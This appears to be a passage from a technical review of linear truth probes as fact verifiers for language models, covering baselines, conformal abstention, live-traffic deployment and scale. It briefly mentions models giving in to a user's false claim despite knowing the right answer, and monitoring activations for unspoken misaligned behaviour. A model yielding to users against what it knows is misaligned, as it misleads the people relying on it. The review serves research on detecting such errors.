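The probe also has to beat the recalibrated logit margin, fitted on the same labelled claims and read from the same run. For free-text answers, the matching baseline is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words it wrote, adjusted for length. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared this baseline with linear probes on 500 trivia questions. Confidence detected wrong answers better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROCs were 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The probes may have performed well below their best because they had so few questions to train on, but confidence needed no training.

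Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have a niche because they can flag a likely error before the model writes anything. This advantage applies to free text, where confidence depends on the words written, but not to true/false questions, where the logit margin is available as early as the probe's output.

### Checking text that models write themselves

In real use, a verifier would often face the model's own answers, whose errors sound plausible to the model.

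*Probing the Geometry of Truth* used a probe trained only on plain statements to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and kept those the probe rated more likely true than false. This kept 80.3% of the answers and raised the share that were correct from 55.3% to 64.1%. The filter is useful, since these figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones.

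Servedio and colleagues got a much weaker result on Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. They asked each trivia question ten times, used GPT-4o mini to mark the answers, and kept only the questions the model got right about half the time. Probes trained on this data and tested on questions from a different quiz site averaged 55–59% accuracy, depending on the layer, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. The same kind of probe had reached 83% on Azaria and Mitchell's template-made statements.

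Plausible wording alone doesn't explain the drop. When Servedio and colleagues instead kept the templates but chose false statements to which Llama assigned high probability, accuracy was still 74–77% at the best layer.

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the gap between the two studies of model-written answers. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, a probe can raise the accuracy of the answers it keeps by recognising subjects the model knows well, without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Servedio and colleagues removed most of that advantage by keeping only questions on which the model was split. Their test is harder than ordinary use but closer to what a verifier needs, since false claims can also be about familiar subjects, such as a famous monument.

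*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also reports an encouraging result on misleading context. On exam questions, the probes' scores hardly changed when three of the five correctly answered examples in the prompt were replaced with wrongly answered ones. However, wrong examples put a different kind of pressure on a model than a user's opinion does, and this comparison doesn't show how much they misled the model itself.

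### Claims that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with only two labels has to place every claim between true and false, even claims the model has learned nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested this with sentences about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained on true and false statements often labelled these sentences true or false with high confidence, even when given a way to abstain.

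The proposed remedy is a probe with a third label, "neither", alongside "true" and "false". It combines a detector for each label and searches all the tokens in the statement for a signal, rather than only the last one. Across 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it outperformed the two-label probes and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

The method also includes a principled way to abstain, called conformal prediction. The researcher sets a tolerated error rate α, say 10%, and uses a held-out set of labelled claims to find how high a label's score must be. Each new claim then receives every label that qualifies, in a set C, such that

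P(correct label is in C) ≥ 1 − α

If the set C contains only "false", the verifier can give that answer. If C contains both "true" and "false", the verifier should abstain. If C is empty, the claim is unlike anything in the held-out data.

The guarantee requires new claims to resemble the held-out ones, and a new framing can break that condition. It also applies only to the average over all claims, so a verifier can fail on misleading prompts even when the held-out set includes them. For example, if a quarter of the prompts are misleading, the prediction set could contain the correct label for only 69% of them and 97% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. A verifier should therefore check the guarantee separately for each framing.

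"Neither" also covers several situations that call for different responses. Invented cities represent facts missing from the model's training data. For a contested claim, the training data may contain plenty of material on both sides. Other claims are too vague to judge. On PopQA, Bhandari and colleagues found that models often replied with requests to clarify which person or thing a question referred to, and the automatic scoring marked those replies as incorrect. It is unclear whether the three-label probe can handle contested or vague claims, because its "neither" examples were all invented names.

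### Probes on live traffic

Google uses probes to detect misuse in versions of Gemini that are available to the public. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced a probe that checks facts in a live product. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic describes a growing need to monitor activations for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

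Research on factual errors has moved towards long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) aim to detect made-up names and other specifics as a model writes them. The project closest to a working verifier is *Features as Rewards* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models. One probe finds factual claims in the answers of Gemma 3 12B, and another predicts whether each is false. The model then corrects or retracts the flagged claims, and further probes grade these repairs.

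The company reports 58% fewer false claims on 999 held-out prompts. That figure includes the effects of training the model further and choosing the best of 32 attempted repairs. Adding the probes and repairs to the original model reduced false claims by roughly 31%. Much of the benefit came in later text, because the model was less likely to build on an error it had just corrected. The prompts asked for factual writing, so the results don't show what the probes would do when a user insists on something false.

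Running any probe on live traffic also takes careful engineering. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for this, written at the company that publishes it. The library doesn't include trained probes. Serving software processes many users' requests together and reshuffles them at every step, so the library has to match each activation to its request every time. A mistake could apply the probe to another user's claim. In Llama-type models on vLLM, a common serving system, the obvious place to read a layer returns only the feed-forward output, but the probe needs the whole residual stream. The probe would still produce a score, with no sign that the input was wrong.

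The library can stop a reply when a probe raises an alarm or just log the alarm. An operator must also decide what happens if the probe takes too long to respond. For a fact verifier, the sensible default is to abstain, because users can't tell an unchecked verdict from a checked one.

### Knowledge that has to come from outside

Even a perfect probe would detect what the model has learned, which may differ from the truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that truth probes probably capture a mixture of fact and widely held belief, because models learn largely by imitating human writing. If a misconception is common enough in the training data, the probe and the verdict may both label it true under every framing. Such a claim would lower accuracy without raising the flip share, which is another reason to report both.

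If a model finished training before an election, it can't contain the result, and a probe can't recover it. Better training labels don't fix this. Goodfire took its labels from Gemini 2.5 with web search, but its probes still classify new claims using only Gemma's activations. For recent and contested claims, the verifier needs sources that it can look up and show to the user.

Adding those sources to the prompt creates a problem, because a probe that accepts a document's claims may also accept a user's, and the verifier needs it to accept only the document's. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes trained on plain facts could also judge answers whose evidence was in a supplied passage, which is useful when the passage is reliable. The test set should therefore pair true and false claims with reliable documents, unreliable documents and bare opinions, and label each claim by whether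 it is in fact true.

### Access and size

Running a probe on a model requires its weights, or a company willing to share its activations. Users of closed commercial models may be able to get around this by having a second, open model read the text. *A Single Direction of Truth* uses a linear probe on such an "observer" model to detect statements that depart from a given source. Checking a claim against the world is a different task, because the observer can draw only on what it has learned itself. Probing the observer also can't show whether the closed model had the right answer but gave in to the user. And if the observer sees only the bare claim, asking it directly is again a simpler option.

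Evidence from the largest models is scarce. The experiments on opinions and truth probes stop at about 72 billion parameters, and many use models a tenth of that size. Probes can still be used on larger models. Han, Band and colleagues, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, compared ways of detecting errors in long answers on open models of up to 405 billion parameters, and Goodfire published a guide in February 2026 to collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Neither shows how framing affects a probe at that scale. Since the reversals Lampinen and colleagues found grew stronger with model size, a verifier that passes on a small model needs testing again on the model it will check.
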